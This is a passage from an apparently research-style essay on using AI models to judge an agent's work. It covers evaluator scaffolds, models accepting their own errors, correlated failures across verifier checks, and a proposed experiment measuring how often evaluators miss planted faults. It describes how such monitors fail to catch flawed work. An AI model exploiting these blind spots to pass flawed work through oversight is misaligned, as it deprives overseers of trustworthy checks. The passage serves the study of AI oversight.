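The agent's scaffold is suited to finishing a task, which can make it poor for judging one. Yang and Wang showed how much a small part of the scaffold matters by rerunning four Claude models after replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. They did not tell the models to look for flaws.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" | Valid problems solved, "flawed" |
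|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The new answer format made all four models better at rejecting impossible problems and three of them worse at solving valid ones. If this trade-off also holds for agents, one scaffold is unlikely to be best for both jobs.

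Other changes to the judge's instructions also have large effects. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), judges detected 31% of omitted reasoning steps with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, with false alarms at 20% both times. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. *Hard2Verify* found that asking for a verdict on every step, and taking the first step judged wrong as the first error, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at finding the first error from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered a smaller model's score from 45.2 to 33.6, so a judging format needs testing on the particular weights.

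Scaffolds for judging usually split the work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a scaffold in which one component searches widely for possible errors and another checks whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The reasoning is that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one, so most of the compute should go into the search. Kwok and colleagues had their judge score agent runs on three criteria separately. Any single criterion identified the successful run in 75% to 76% of pairs, and all three together did so in only 78%.

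It is also unclear whether the evaluator should have the policy's whole history. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts. A fresh session that saw only the finished piece had an F1 score of 28.6%. A single review in the session that produced the work scored 27.1%, a sub-agent that knew the context scored 23.8%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The fresh session was not significantly better than the single review or the sub-agent. These pieces were short enough to judge on their own. A four-hour agent run leaves evidence that the finished code does not contain, so history may help an evaluator judge a long run even if it hurt slightly in this test.

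The best evaluator may also have something that the policy lacks. *RLSR* (2025) suggests letting the judge run code when the model that produced the answer could not, because checking then becomes much easier than producing. Sharing every part is therefore a poor design goal, since it may include parts that interfere with judging and it rules out extra tools. But none of these studies tested a full acting scaffold, such as a commercial coding agent's, as a judge against a purpose-built one on the same weights, so we don't know how much a company would lose by reusing the agent's scaffold.

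### Shared errors

If the agent misreads the clinic chain's rule about cancelled appointments, a copy with the same specification may well misread it the same way. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens with six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session, without knowing which model had written them. On average, models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

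A model might accept its own errors because it accepts nearly everything, or because its errors are plausible to anyone. In *Hard2Verify*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own proofs, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs. Jin and colleagues controlled for both explanations, and all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

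Having the copy redo the work doesn't solve the problem. When Jin and colleagues asked each model to answer again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Larger language models also repeat their errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by a Claude Sonnet model. All three further samples repeated the error in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Claude Sonnet cases. There were few cases, but they show that an error can survive several fresh attempts.

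Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what shared errors do to a company that asks for several verdicts and accepts only work that passes every check. Suppose half of the work is flawed, each check wrongly accepts 30% of flawed work, and no check rejects sound work. If the checks erred independently, two of them would let through 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of flawed work. Now suppose that the verdicts of two checks on the same flawed work have a correlation of 0.3. The share that passes both is

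0.3² + 0.3 × (0.3 × 0.7) = 15.3%

Flawed work that gets past the first check tends to fool this judge, so the second check accepts about half of it instead of 30%. The table shows how often accepted work is sound as the number of checks grows.

| Checks | If errors were independent | With correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
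| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

If the judge never catches some flaws, extra checks eventually stop helping. For example, when half of the work is flawed and a tenth of the flaws are invisible to the judge, at most 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, of accepted work can be sound. These calculations use assumed numbers, and Han tested them only on simulated data. A company would have to measure its own correlation, which it can do with two verdicts on each of the policy's flawed outputs.

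Changing the copy's context seems to do little to make its errors less similar to the policy's, although the usual proposal is for the company to change the copy's prompt, tools or evidence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the lists of errors found in different review sessions, dividing the number of findings two sessions shared by the number that either made. Sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62%, and a reviewer in a fresh session overlapped with one in the original session by 60%. Sessions with different models shared only 37% to 46%.

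Changing the evidence looks more promising. Jin and colleagues had the same model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers disagreed, they turned the disagreement into a narrow question about the image. A fresh session answered that question without seeing either answer, and its observation decided the verdict. In an early trial, this caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, and overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The method starts from a disagreement, so it is unlikely to catch an error that the second attempt repeats, which may be why it missed three quarters of the errors. For software, the equivalent is to run the clock-change test rather than ask the copy again whether the time zones look right, although somebody still has to think of the test.

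Using a different model as the judge also helps, but only somewhat. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of vision-language models, found that errors had a correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.21 among ten judges, but judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlation among more accurate models, so using a different judge may help less as models improve. Step 1 of the parity argument also no longer holds, because a different model doesn't have the policy's weights.

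### How to test a parity claim

"The evaluator is as capable as the policy" is too vague to test. The clinic company could instead test, for example, whether the evaluator, in a stated configuration, misses at most 10% of serious faults in this agent's systems and raises false alarms on at most 5% of the sound systems.

The company would collect 300 of the agent's booking systems that had passed a long hidden test suite and a human review. An engineer would plant one fault in a copy of each, giving 300 pairs, and write a hidden test for each pair that the sound version passes and the faulty copy fails. Half of the faults should be omissions, such as a missing check for the clock change, because judges often miss these.

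If the evaluator can read the run record, planting a fault only in the finished code creates a mismatch, because the agent's notes still describe the version without the fault. The evaluator may catch the fault from the mismatch, or trust the notes and miss it. The engineer can avoid this by planting the fault partway through the run, letting the agent continue, and keeping only the runs in which the agent doesn't repair it.

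Planted faults also aren't the agent's own mistakes. Han argues that only the policy's own errors can show how often a related judge shares its blind spots. He cites a 2025 result by Tsui that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. So the company should add 100 systems in which the hidden tests or the reviewers found faults that the agent itself had introduced. If a copy does as well as a different model on planted faults but worse on these 100, shared errors are the likely reason.

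The evaluator should return a verdict, a description of the fault and a test that triggers it. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) treats producing such a test as a separate task, in which a model has to find an input that satisfies a claim's conditions but makes its conclusion false. For the clinic, that would be a permitted sequence of bookings that puts two patients in one slot. Recording all three results would show whether the evaluator missed a fault or, as in Yang and Wang's experiment, found it but reported the system as sound. The test also helps distinguish false alarms from real faults that nobody planted. If it exposes a fault in a supposedly sound system, the company should correct its answer key.

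The company would then run six versions of the evaluator on the same 700 systems. One version shares every part with the policy, and each of the other five differs from that version in one respect.

| Evaluator | Change |
|---|---|
| Everything shared | None |
| Less compute | 24 minutes instead of four hours |
| No tools | No test runner or database |
| No run state | Only the specification and the finished code |
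| Judging scaffold | Separate steps for proposing and confirming faults |
| Different weights | Another company's model of similar strength |

Each version should judge every system at least twice, both to estimate the correlation between verdicts and because models vary more than a single run suggests. With the same prompts, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of Yang and Wang's 30 impossible problems in three runs, then 12 in a fourth about a day later. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed.

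The 300 pairs would give the company about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in missed faults between the full version and any other version, if the two versions disagree on a quarter of the faults and the company allows for making five comparisons. But 300 pairs are too few to show that an error rate is very low. An evaluator that missed none of the 300 planted faults could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 faults without a miss.

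The experiment would need 8,400 verdicts, two from each of six versions on each of 700 systems. If every version except the one with less compute used its full four hours per verdict, the total would be about 28,600 hours of agent time, roughly 18 times what the agent needed to build the 400 original systems. The company should report agent time next to the error rates, since a version that catches slightly fewer faults in a tenth of the time may be the better choice. To learn only whether the run record matters, the company could start by comparing two versions on 100 pairs with one verdict each. That would take at most 1,600 hours and could detect a difference of about 15 points.

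Yang and Wang's study is the closest to this design. It pairs each flawed problem with a sound one, tests the same models on both solving and rejecting problems, counts false alarms and varies the answer format separately. But it has only 30 pairs, the flaws are in the questions rather than the model's work, and the models had no tools. Song planted errors in model-written work and varied what the reviewer knew, but used only 30 pieces and did not vary tools or compute. Jin and colleagues used models' own errors and compared every judge with every producer, though only for small models and images. AJ-Bench varied the judge's tools, and Sheshanarayana and Goli varied how much of the run the judge saw. None of these studies varied weights, compute, tools, run state and scaffold one at a time on the same set of finished agent work.
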